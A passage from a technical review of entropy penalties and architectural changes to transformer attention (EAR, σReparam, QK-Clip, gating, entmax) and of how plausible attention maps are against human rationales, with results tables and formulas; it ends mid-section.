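They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of tweets about women, one in English and one in Italian, and on an English set covering many targets. They measured bias on synthetic sentences, made by filling templates such as "I love all ___" with identity terms. For each term, half of the sentences were hateful. The AUC in the table measures how well the model separates hateful from harmless sentences about the same group, averaged over groups. All figures are percentages, so guessing gives an AUC of 50.

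| Measure | English misogyny | Italian misogyny | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 on real tweets | 69.6 → 70.9 | 81.6 → 83.3 | 64.7 → 83.1 |
| AUC on synthetic sentences | 71.0 → 80.1 | 47.3 → 48.6 | 69.4 → 74.3 |
| Weighted F1 on synthetic sentences | 58.2 → 62.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 50.2 → 40.1 |

The English misogyny results are the most convincing because bias clearly dropped and accuracy improved slightly. A rival method that uses a word list reached an AUC of 78.1 on the same synthetic sentences, but its weighted F1 on real tweets was only 57.4. Its AUC fell to 68.6 when the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from the list.

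The Italian model was close to guessing on the synthetic sentences both with and without EAR, so those results say little about bias.

The largest gain, from 64.7 to 83.1, comes mostly from unbalanced classes. In that test set, 88% of the tweets are hateful, so a classifier that labels every tweet as hateful would score about 82.8. The fall in F1 on the balanced synthetic sentences also suggests that the EAR model applies the hateful label too often. But AUC, which does not depend on the classification threshold, improved.

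It is hard to attribute these gains to the penalty because the EAR models were also trained differently. The standard recipe stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for five epochs, but the EAR models trained for 20 epochs without early stopping. Ten runs took 22 hours with EAR and 7 hours with plain BERT. Attanasio and colleagues note that the penalty adds no significant computing time, so the EAR models seem to have trained about three times as long.

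EAR's second softmax also made the penalty very weak. For a tweet of 30 tokens, the entropy of the flattened weights can only range from 3.37 nats at full collapse to 3.40 at uniform attention. With a strength of 0.01 and 12 layers, the penalty can change the loss by at most 0.004. It could still matter late in fine-tuning, when the training loss is close to zero, but a fair test would need plain BERT models that also trained for 20 epochs.

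### EAR in replies to hate speech

In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) used EAR to train GPT-2 to write replies that counter hateful posts. Such models often produce vague replies that would suit almost any post. Seven annotators rated how specific each reply was from 1 to 5. Some tests covered groups that appeared in the training data, and others covered a group that the researchers had left out. The model generated replies using either contrastive search, which discourages repetition, or beam search, which looks for the most probable wording.

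| Test | Method of generation | Specificity without EAR | Specificity with EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar groups | Contrastive search | 2.62 | 2.45 |
| Familiar groups | Beam search | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Unfamiliar groups | Contrastive search | 2.18 | 2.26 |
| Unfamiliar groups | Beam search | 2.10 | 2.29 |

EAR helped with unfamiliar groups, although the gains were small for a five-point scale. For familiar groups, it made replies less specific in one case and changed almost nothing in the other. Replies became more repetitive in all four settings.

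The researchers compared EAR with KLAR, a penalty that pulls attention towards a chosen distribution instead of a uniform one. KLAR minimises $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,t)$, where the target $t$ gives 40% of the attention to words on a hand-made list of identity terms and stereotypes, and divides the rest equally among the other words. In both tests with unfamiliar groups, KLAR's replies overlapped more with human-written replies, while EAR's were more specific. However, KLAR needs a word list, a requirement that EAR was meant to remove.

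### Sharpening attention in language models

Some language models have the opposite problem, with too many heads spreading their attention almost uniformly. In *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied versions of GPT-2 that run on encrypted text. Encryption makes certain operations very slow, so they removed layer normalisation and the nonlinear functions between attention layers.

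Training this stripped model failed outright. Entropy collapsed in the deeper layers, while many heads in the early layers had nearly uniform attention. Learned scaling factors stopped the collapse but left the early heads diffuse. Jha and Reagen then added a penalty for each head $h$:

$$\big(H_h - \theta_h \log T\big)^2 \quad \text{if } |H_h - \theta_h \log T| > \gamma \log T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

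Here $H_h$ is the head's mean entropy, $T$ is the text length and $\theta_h$ is a learned target for that head. The tolerance γ was 0.2. The aim was to reduce high entropy, but the formula also penalises a head whose entropy is too far below its target. Because the target is learned, training can also reduce the penalty by moving the target towards the head's current entropy.

| Perplexity (lower is better) | Ordinary GPT-2 | Stripped, with scaling | With penalty and temperatures |
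|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 128 tokens | 2.69 | 3.48 | 3.21 |
| Code, 256 tokens | 2.35 | 3.03 | 2.92 |
| Code, 128 tokens, 18 layers | 2.56 | 3.24 | 3.13 |
| Books, 512 tokens | 21.29 | 28.59 | 26.55 |

The improvement ranges from 3% to 8%, and the ordinary model still performs much better. The last column also includes learned softmax temperatures. For training on code, these started at 0.01, which multiplies every logit by 100 and sharpens attention before the penalty has any effect. The comparison does not separate the effect of the temperatures from that of the penalty, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown.

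*Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a related method that penalises only excess entropy, with a learned strength for each head and optional temperatures. It reports up to 20% better perplexity in models such as GPT-2, though this is the best case and doesn't show the typical gain. Attention in the early layers became sharper, the most diffuse heads disappeared and heads overlapped less.

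In *Entropy– and Distance-Regularized Attention Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Araabi, Niculae and Monz found that translation models with plenty of training data often have sharply peaked attention, while models with little data spread it over the whole sentence. Their method encourages the low-data models to focus on the essential words.

### Sharpening at test time

A penalty can also adapt a trained model to unfamiliar images. *LookSharp* (Mali and Shelhamer, 2025) starts with an image transformer that was 83.57% accurate on ordinary photographs and 47.54% accurate on heavily corrupted ones. For each batch of 128 test images, the method takes one training step, without labels, to lower attention entropy, then predicts and resets the model. The penalty applies to the last layer, where it covers attention to the image patches from the summary token that the classifier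 uses. Computing entropy for each head and then averaging worked better than averaging the heads' attention first.

| Test-time penalty | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.54% | 83.57% |
| Attention entropy | 52.89% | 82.95% |
| Entropy of the predicted classes | 53.47% | not given |
| Both | 54.02% | 83.80% |

Lowering the entropy of the predictions, an established technique, worked slightly better than lowering attention entropy. Doing both raised accuracy by only 0.55 points over lowering prediction entropy alone. The attention penalty helped most with distortions that blur an image. On images with elastic distortion, it raised accuracy from 33.9% to 47.6%, while the prediction penalty reached 42.4%. With Gaussian noise, the attention penalty lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 32.9%.

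Mali and Shelhamer chose the learning rates by average accuracy on the same corrupted test images. They did this for every method, so the ranking is probably fair, but the accuracies may be somewhat too high.

### Correlations presented as causes

Most of these papers motivate their penalty with a correlation between entropy and performance, and the sign of the correlation varies.

- In AEM, slides with higher attention entropy had higher accuracy, and training runs with higher entropy had higher AUC. But a slide with many abnormal cells gives attention more places to go and is also easier to classify.
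- Bonaldi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between a reply's attention entropy and its specificity, and took this as confirmation that broad attention makes replies more specific. Entropy tends to rise with text length, however, and longer replies have more room for specific content. When they raised entropy through training, specificity fell in one of the four tests.
- Jha and Reagen compared two models without layer normalisation. The one with fewer high-entropy heads had 8.2% better perplexity, and they write that the difference in entropy "results in" the improvement. The models also used different nonlinear functions, which could affect perplexity directly.
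- In Mali and Shelhamer's image model, higher entropy went with lower accuracy. Blur spreads attention, but it also removes detail that the classifier needs.

Changing the entropy and measuring the result is a better test. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) did this for three attention heads. Training a model first on abstract data, such as operations on a stack, improved its later performance on a task called Haystack. Three useful heads in the trained model had an average entropy of 0.8. The researchers also trained models without this preparation, using a penalty to push three heads to the same entropy. Over ten runs, these models did substantially worse than the prepared ones. The low entropy appeared to be a by-product of what the heads had learned, because sharpening attention does not determine which token a head attends to.

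The experiments with AEM and LookSharp change entropy directly, so they are stronger evidence than the correlations that motivated them. They do not prove that only entropy matters, because each penalty also changes the model's parameters in other ways.

### What separates the cases?

How a model's attention is distributed before the penalty best explains whether spreading or sharpening helps. ABMIL concentrates its weight on a few patches and benefits from spreading. Sharpening helps Jha and Reagen's stripped model, which has many nearly uniform heads, and an image model whose attention has become diffuse because the photographs are blurred. The pattern also appears within studies. AEM helped less with attention mechanisms that were already varied, and LookSharp helped most with several of the corruptions that spread attention furthest.

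The number of informative tokens affects how far a model can spread its attention without losing accuracy. On LBC, uniform attention is nearly as good as learned attention, and the model tolerates a strong penalty. On CAMELYON16, uniform attention is close to useless, and the best λ is 20 times smaller. ABMIL's attention was too concentrated on both datasets, so it needed to be spread out in both cases.

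Only some small datasets call for spreading attention. AEM helped models with only a few hundred training slides, but translation models trained on little data already had attention that was too diffuse. A small dataset may lead a pooling layer to memorise a few patches, while a translation model may have too few training sentences to learn where to attend.

A penalty on a pooling layer has only one distribution to adjust, whereas the heads in a transformer do different things, so a single target is likely to be wrong for some of them. Jha and Reagen address this by giving each head its own target. EAR pushes every layer of a transformer towards uniform attention, but too weakly to be a good test of whether strong spreading would do harm.

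These comparisons involve different models, tasks and penalties, so they are suggestive at best. A cleaner experiment would vary one model's initial entropy and apply both signs of the penalty at several strengths.

### Choosing λ

The published strengths range from 0.00001 to 1, but much of this range comes from how each method adds up its penalty.

| Method | What λ multiplies | Values tried | Value used |
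|---|---|---|---|
| AEM | Negative entropy of one pooling distribution | 0.001–0.02 on CAMELYON16, 0.01–0.2 elsewhere | 0.005 on CAMELYON16, 0.1 elsewhere |
| EAR in BERT | Negative entropy, summed over 12 layers | 0.0001–1 | 0.01 |
| EAR in GPT-2 | Negative entropy, averaged over 24 layers | 0.01–1 | 1 |
| Jha and Reagen | Squared distance from a target entropy | not given | 0.00001 or 0.00005 |

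The larger EAR setting is only about four times as strong per layer as the one used in BERT, although the stated values differ by a factor of 100. It applies to an average over 24 layers, so each layer gets a strength of 1/24, or 0.042. Jha and Reagen's published code sums the penalty over every query in a batch, so with 100 texts of 128 tokens, a strength of 0.00001 on the sum is equivalent to 0.128 on the average over queries.

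Setting λ from the size of the penalty is therefore safer than copying a value from another paper. The most the penalty can add to the loss is λ times the difference in penalty between collapsed and uniform attention, and a researcher can compare this amount with the task loss. AEM's sweeps suggest that the exact value of λ matters less than its order of magnitude, since every positive value tested beat no penalty. The final value is best chosen on validation data, as it was for AEM's reported results and for EAR in GPT-2.

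None of these studies tested an L2 penalty on attention weights, but it would probably behave differently from an entropy penalty on pathology slides. If attention spreads from 10 equally weighted patches to 1,000, entropy rises by 4.6 nats, but the sum of squared weights falls only from 0.1 to 0.001. An L2 penalty would therefore strongly discourage collapse onto one or two patches but have little effect beyond that, while an entropy penalty would keep pushing attention to spread across thousands. The L2 penalty might suit CAMELYON16, where few patches matter. Testing it would be quick, because AEM takes about ten minutes to train on that dataset.

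## Can attention be kept spread without a penalty?

Some methods change the attention layer itself instead of adding a penalty to the training loss. They limit the logits, replace softmax, or let a head output almost nothing without putting its weight on a token. Recent language models use several of these methods, mainly to keep training stable or to remove attention sinks. Neither aim requires attention to be spread, and some of the methods leave it as concentrated as before.

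### σReparam and the link between entropy and divergence

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy while training transformers on images, speech and text. The loss oscillated or diverged when entropy was low. In a well-tuned image transformer, the loss fluctuated early in training just as entropy dipped. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

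Zhai and colleagues then changed entropy directly through the softmax temperature. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 multiplied every logit by ten. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, the cut drove entropy to almost zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy than a model without the cut. Gradient descent diverges when the loss's sharpest curvature is too high for the step size, and they measured that only the early cut pushed curvature past this threshold.

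So a sudden increase in the logits can destabilise training. The experiment does not isolate entropy as the cause, because the cut also changes the gradients that reach the queries and keys. Zhai and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

Their theorem gives the lowest entropy that logits of a given size allow. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most that it can stretch a vector. Let $S$ be the spectral norm of the combined query-key matrix $W_K W_Q^\top$ times that of $XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the token vectors. For $n$ tokens, leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$,

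$$H \ge \log\big(1+(n-1)\beta\big) + \frac{S\sqrt{n(n-1)}\,\beta}{1+(n-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = \exp\left(-S\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the entropy in the worst case, where one logit is $S\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ above all the others, which are equal. Each other token then has β times the top token's weight. For 200 tokens, this lower bound is 5.3 nats when $S$ is 0, 3.7 when it is 5, 0.10 when it is 10, and 0.000008 when it is 20. Attention can therefore collapse when $S$ is large, but it can also stay spread.

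Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\hat W = \frac{\gamma}{\|W\|_2}\,W,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has spectral norm γ. Training can make γ as large as it likes, so σReparam sets no ceiling on the logits, but it does slow their growth. With the Adam optimiser, a single update can raise the spectral norm of a wide matrix a lot, because many small changes add up. Under σReparam, the norm is one parameter and changes at the same pace whatever the width.

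An image classifier with every spectral norm fixed at 1, instead of set by the learned number, also trained stably but reached only 69.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for σReparam and 81.8% for a standard recipe. In a search over eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, the standard model diverged in seven. The σReparam model converged in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%, even without the usual layer normalisation.

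The translation results were more mixed. Zhai and colleagues trained networks with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, using DeepNorm, an existing method for stabilising deep transformers. With DeepNorm alone, two of three runs diverged and the third scored 29.2 BLEU. When they added σReparam, no runs diverged, but the average score was 28.0.

Even with σReparam, entropy in the image classifier fell throughout training, though smoothly and from a higher level. The method prevents a sudden collapse but doesn't keep attention spread. In Hong and Lee's small model, σReparam was barely more tolerant of different learning rates than plain softmax.

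### Normalised queries and capped logits

Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a fixed length before the dot product. In the usual version, that length is $\sqrt d$, so the logits stay between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. With 64-dimensional keys, the largest possible gap between two logits is 16, which still allows attention to collapse onto one of 200 tokens.

Many models also multiply the normalised vectors by learned gains, which removes the limit. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes the consequences in a model for tabular data. Without normalisation, the query and key matrices grew until the gradients and the loss jumped. With normalisation and learned gains, the gains kept growing while the loss stayed almost constant, and the gradients rose only later. The released model omits the gains. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OPEN-1B and Gemma 3 also omit them, while OLMo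 2 and Qwen 3 include them.

It also matters which vectors the model normalises together. OLMo 3 normalises all the heads of a layer jointly, so one head can have very large queries if the others have small ones. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that in this design a few heads came to dominate, their attention became highly concentrated, and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

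QK-Clip, which Kimi K2 uses, acts only when a logit gets too large. *Motif 3* (2026) explains that the method checks each head's largest logit after every training step and, if that logit exceeds a threshold, scales down the head's query and key matrices. The check adds almost no overhead because FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that never stores the full table of logits, already tracks the maximum in each row.

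Large attention logits can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B. Between 26 and 28 heads exceeded 100, Kimi K2's clipping threshold, and all of them were attention-sink heads. Their logits hardly grew in further training, so clipping was unnecessary.

Two experiments suggest that such limits work more by controlling the gradients and the numerical range than by spreading attention. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares interventions applied at the same point in a failing low-precision run. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs. Capping the scores inside softmax also worked, but only if the cap's derivative reduced the gradients flowing back to the queries and keys.

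*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two language models that differ only in a cap on the query-key weights. The uncapped model crashed after 104,000 steps, while the capped one trained through the same period with a steady loss of 3.0 to 3.1. Attention still became sharply peaked in the head the researchers monitored in the capped model, so training can be stable without spread attention.

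A fixed temperature above 1 is the simplest limit, but training can cancel it by enlarging the query and key matrices. It has a lasting effect only if something else limits the size of those matrices, or if a developer applies it after training.

### Replacing softmax

Sigmoid attention computes each weight as $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, so raising one token's weight does not lower the others. When Gu and colleagues repeated their switch from softmax to sigmoid in a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%. The 7-billion-parameter comparison by Varre and colleagues gave a result in the same direction, as did a ReLU model that Ran-Milo trained on the trigger task.

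A sigmoid head can still concentrate on one token, giving it a weight of 0.99 and all the others nearly zero. The weights also no longer sum to one, so researchers have to rescale them before computing entropy.

Entmax has the opposite purpose, which is to keep attention focused in long texts. Suppose one logit is 5 above all the others. Softmax gives that token a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only 0.015 among 10,000. Vasylenko, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that if the logits stay within fixed limits, the normalised entropy of softmax attention tends to 1 as the text grows. They replace softmax with

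$$a_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where τ makes the weights sum to one. This approaches softmax as α approaches 1 and equals sparsemax at α = 2. Tokens below the threshold get exactly zero, so adding more of them changes nothing. The entropy cannot exceed the log of the number of tokens that still have weight.

With a fixed α, entmax may discard too many tokens, so their full method also multiplies the logits by a factor that depends on the text length and the query. After training on sequences of only 64 tokens, their model scored 76.7% on a recall task with 65,000 tokens. A new position encoding contributed to this score and also helped softmax.

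### Letting a head output nothing

Another change leaves softmax in place but adds a term to its denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(b) + \sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller (2023) that sets $b = 0$, which makes the extra term 1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version with a learned $b$ for each head, which lets the head attend to no token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines the same method with normalised queries and keys.

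For given logits, this term does not spread attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights are the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a single factor,

$$g = \frac{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}{\exp(b)+\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

If softmax gives (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and $g$ is 0.1, the scaled weights are (0.097, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001). The head contributes a tenth as much, but the first token still has 97% of the total weight.

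The extra term also does not always remove the sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows that gpt-oss still has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers. The suggested reason is that the extra term has no value vector, so it can reduce a head's output but cannot add a constant to it. The model may still use the first token for that.

The term can still improve a model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tests a 32-billion-parameter model in which most layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Adding a learned $b$ raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.9 to 58.3. A model whose layers all attend to the whole text scored 57.3. Layers with short windows usually cannot attend to the first token, which may be why they benefit from another place to put unwanted weight.

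Output gates give a head finer control. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The gates added less than 2% to the running time. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that the gate weakens the gradients through a sink token's value during training.

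Most of the gain in perplexity did not depend on removing the sink. When all heads shared the same gate values, the first token kept 30.1% of the attention, yet perplexity was 5.801. Normalising each head's output instead of gating it gave 5.847. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra nonlinearity between the value and output matrices.

Removing the sink may help more with long texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the models with and without gates scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a long-text benchmark (79.8 and 79.5). After Qiu and colleagues extended the range to 128,000 tokens without retraining, the model with gates scored 58.8 and the model without them scored 31.7. In the last layer, the gates strengthened attention's focus on individual tokens, so they did not make attention broad everywhere.

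In later experiments, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates removed most sinks when they depended on the input, but not when they depended only on position or on the token's initial embedding. A single gate shared by all heads also worked less well. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about 1 million parameters, where changing the training objective alone removed most of the sink. They note that Kimi K3 has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers, but that its developers published no measurements of sinks.

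### Compared with a penalty

| Method | Active at inference? | Target for the map | Main cost | Effect on concentration | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading penalty | No | Uniform, or a chosen entropy | Tuning λ and computing the penalty | Raises entropy, even in useful heads | None of those below |
| Higher temperature | Yes | None | Almost none | Raises entropy unless training cancels it | None of those below |
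| σReparam | No, merged into the weights | None | Estimating spectral norms in training | Slows the fall in entropy | None of those below |
| Query-key normalisation | Yes | None | A small extra computation | Sets a floor on entropy if there are no gains | DeepSeek-V4, Gemma 3, OPEN-1B, Qwen 3 |
| QK-Clip | No | None | Choosing a threshold | Limits extreme logits, but attention can stay peaked | Kimi K2, Motif 3 |
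| Sigmoid attention | Yes | None | Training with a new attention function | Removes most sinks, not low entropy | None of those below |
| Entmax | Yes | None, but allows exact zeros | Specialised code | Keeps entropy low in long texts | None of those below |
| Learned sink logit | Yes | None | One number per head | Shrinks output without spreading it; sinks may remain | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 |
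| Output gate | Yes | None | Under 2% more running time | Removes most of the sink, not low entropy | Kimi K3 |

Only the penalty specifies how the finished attention map should look, so it is the more direct way to get a broad map. It is a poor way to remove sinks, because it also penalises heads that copy a single token, whereas a gate lets those heads stay sharp. But a penalty adds no computation after training, and a developer can apply it during fine-tuning without changing the architecture.

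### When attention is too even

Spreading attention too evenly can make token vectors alike, because uniform attention gives every query the same average and this repeats over many layers. This failure is called rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank 1. In a network made only of attention layers, the differences between token vectors shrink exponentially with depth. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, slow the collapse by preserving part of each token's own vector.

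The danger applies to any method that spreads attention, whether through a large λ, a high temperature or a tight cap on the logits. It also grows with text length, because when the logits are capped at a fixed value, the maximum weight a token can receive falls as tokens are added. When Vasylenko and colleagues lengthened the input to a six-layer softmax model, the differences between token representations shrank towards zero. With entmax, the differences persisted up to 128,000 tokens.

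Rank collapse is not simply the opposite of entropy collapse, however, because the two can occur together. If every query puts all its weight on the same token, entropy is zero and the outputs are identical. The outputs stay distinct if each query puts all its weight on a different token, although entropy is still zero. Tokens stay distinct when queries attend differently, which they can do while each spreads its weight over several tokens.

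Bao and colleagues show how a model might avoid both failures. They study the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix, adjusted for how the token vectors vary. If the eigenvalues have a sum far from zero, the matrix must be large, which slows rank collapse. If the sum of their squares is small, the spectral norm stays down, which raises the entropy floor of Zhai and colleagues. The two conditions are compatible if the eigenvalues are nearly equal. For example, 128 eigenvalues of 1 have a sum of 128. A single eigenvalue of 128, with the rest at zero, gives the same sum but a spectral norm 128 times as large.

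When the eigenvalues are equal and the token vectors vary equally in all directions, a logit is proportional to the dot product of two token vectors. Each token then attends most to tokens similar to itself, so attention differs between queries, while the logits stay moderate. Bao and colleagues call this attention localised, meaning that only a few tokens are likely to influence the gradient, but its entropy can still be fairly high.

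To test the idea, they trained one-layer language models on Wikipedia text with a penalty on the query-key matrix. One term penalised its sum of squares, and the other penalised any difference between its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) and 1. As they strengthened the second term, entropy rose and perplexity improved. This method still uses a penalty, but on parameters instead of attention weights.

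The experiment fits the theory only loosely. The theory approximates softmax and assumes that tokens follow a random walk. If the token vectors have unit variance in every direction, it predicts strong localisation in a model of this size only when the trace is well above 23, but the penalty's target was a trace of 1. Bao and colleagues also say they cannot yet explain why localised attention improves performance.

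## Which attention maps can people read, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Researchers who want readable attention maps disagree about whether the maps should be broad or narrow. In pathology, they usually complain that maps are too narrow. If a slide contains thousands of cancerous patches and the map shows ten, a pathologist cannot see the rest of the evidence, so AEM's developers present their broader heat maps as an improvement. Researchers who work on language usually object to maps that are too broad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, calls diffuse attention difficult to interpret and audit.

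An attention map can highlight far fewer or far more words or patches than a person would point to when explaining the same decision. Most studies of readable text classifiers start with maps that are too broad, so they sharpen attention or steer it towards words that people have chosen.

### Scoring a map against human highlights

The most direct way to test whether people can read a map is to show it to them and check what they understand. Most studies use an easier method, in which annotators highlight the words that justify each label and researchers score how well the attention weights match the highlights. This measures plausibility, and the result depends on which score they use.

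The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) measures whether the highlighted words rank above the others. Other scores require first selecting words from the map, for example by rescaling the weights from 0 to 1 and keeping the words with weights above 0.5. Intersection over union (IoU) is then the number of words in both the selected and highlighted sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

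Suppose annotators highlight "hate" and "awful" in "I hate this awful film". The three maps below start from the same logits, but these are multiplied by 0.2 in the flat map and by 8 in the sharp map.

| Map | Weights on the five words | Normalised entropy | Selected words | IoU | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.16, 0.24, 0.16, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.99 | hate, awful, film | 0.67 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.05, 0.38, 0.05, 0.34, 0.18 | 0.83 | hate, awful | 1 | 1 |
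| Sharp | 0.00, 0.71, 0.00, 0.29, 0.00 | 0.38 | hate | 0.50 | 1 |

AUPRC is perfect for all three maps because they rank the words in the same order. If researchers compute AUPRC separately for each text, a penalty can therefore raise it only by changing that ranking. Despite the flat map's perfect AUPRC, a reader who saw it as shades of colour could hardly tell the words apart. IoU is best for the middle map.

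### Sharpening a recurrent classifier

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three penalties on three datasets with human highlights:

- e-SNLI has about 549,000 pairs of sentences for training. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
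- HateXplain has about 15,000 social media posts for training, labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.
- Yelp-Hat has about 3,500 restaurant reviews.

The classifier runs a recurrent network over the text in both directions, which gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. Attention pooling then combines these vectors. For e-SNLI, the model pools the two sentences separately, which gives one attention map per sentence.

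The first penalty is λ times the normalised entropy, so it sharpens attention. Mild sharpening improved AUPRC, but Nguyen and colleagues call the gain marginal. They report an improvement on all three datasets in one passage but none on Yelp-Hat in another. *Filtering and regularization to improve the plausibility of attention weights in NLI*, a forerunner of this study, also found that sharpening improved plausibility on e-SNLI.

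Stronger sharpening did harm. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks, and the second says that two children are on a rug. As λ rose, words dropped out of both maps until, at λ = 0.06, only "with" was left in the first sentence and "rug" in the second. At that setting, the F-score over the dataset had fallen from 0.815 to about 0.793.

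The penalty can leave attention on a useless word like "with" because it uses no information about which words matter. It only exaggerates existing differences between the attention weights.

The fall in F-score is small given that the map has lost almost all its content, probably because the recurrent network's vector for "with" also carries information about the children and the rug. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) raises a related objection to sharpening in general. In its text-classification experiments, sparse attention could help identify influential internal vectors, but not a small set of influential words.

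The number of recurrent layers had a larger effect than any of the penalties. When Nguyen and colleagues used three or five layers instead of one, the classifier became more accurate, but the maps matched human highlights less well. Extra layers mix more context into each word's vector, which helps prediction but makes the words harder to tell apart, and no choice of λ removes this trade-off between accuracy and readability.

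### Telling attention where to go

The other two penalties push attention towards particular words. One uses the human highlights directly. It applies a sigmoid to each attention logit, so several words can score close to 1 at once, and compares these scores with the highlights using a soft version of IoU. The printed formula rises with the overlap, so adding it to the loss would push attention away from the highlights. Since the maps moved towards them, the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

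The third penalty uses a heuristic target $t$, which gives weight mainly to nouns, verbs and adjectives. In e-SNLI, 73% of the words annotators highlighted belong to these classes. The penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,a)$, and its gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $a_k - t_k$. This gradient is zero when attention matches the target, whereas a sharpening penalty keeps pushing attention towards a single word.

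| Penalty | Match with human highlights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Small gain, lost when λ is too high | Falls quickly as λ rises |
| Human highlights | Improves on all three datasets | Falls on e-SNLI, holds on the other two |
| Heuristic target | Improves on e-SNLI and Yelp-Hat, little effect on HateXplain | Holds |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall on e-SNLI to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that appear in both sentences. A model that compares two sentences may well need those words. An attention map can therefore become more plausible by the annotators' standard while giving less weight to evidence that helps the model.

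The heuristic beat human highlights on Yelp-Hat, where opinion words explain most labels. It had little effect on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The heuristic still depends on annotators, because its target weights for these two datasets come from how often annotators highlighted each word.

### A nearly free improvement in one head

Nguyen and colleagues thought they were unlikely to find a single transformer head or layer with a plausible map. It is easier to train a head to produce one. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT on HateXplain and penalised one of its 144 heads. The penalty covers the attention of the summary token that the classifier uses, and applies only to offensive and hateful posts.

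For a post with $n$ tokens, of which annotators highlighted $k$, let $r_i$ be 1 for the highlighted tokens and 0 for the others. The penalty is

$$\frac1n\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2 = \frac1n\Big(\sum_i a_i^2 \;-\; 2\sum_{i:\,r_i=1} a_i \;+\; k\Big).$$

The first term on the right is the L2 spreading penalty, the second rewards attention to highlighted tokens, and the third is constant. The full penalty is smallest when each highlighted token has a weight of $1/k$ and every other token has zero. It therefore removes attention from most of the post but spreads it evenly over the highlights, which neither a plain spreading penalty nor a plain sharpening penalty can do.

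Eilertsen and colleagues report an IoU F1 score, which counts a match when a map and its highlights overlap by more than half. This score rose from 0.019 without the penalty to 0.572 at a penalty strength of 100, while the macro F1 score for classification stayed about the same.

A penalty strength of 100 is very high. For a post of 25 tokens with five highlighted, moving all the attention from one unrelated token to an even spread over the highlights lowers the penalty by 0.112 before scaling, and so lowers the loss by about 11. Guessing evenly among three classes gives a classification loss of only 1.10. If the classifier had badly needed this head, such a strong penalty would very likely have reduced accuracy. The other 143 heads could still carry whatever information the penalised head no longer did. The map can therefore be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but it may not show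 what the model relied on.

A high score also reflects agreement with particular annotators. One post tells its target to go back where they came from, then adds that the writer does not hate all immigrants. The head gave most weight to "you", "go" and "back" without the penalty, but with it gave more weight to "all" and "hate", as the annotators had. Many readers would find the map produced without the penalty more revealing.

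### Does the choice of words improve accuracy?

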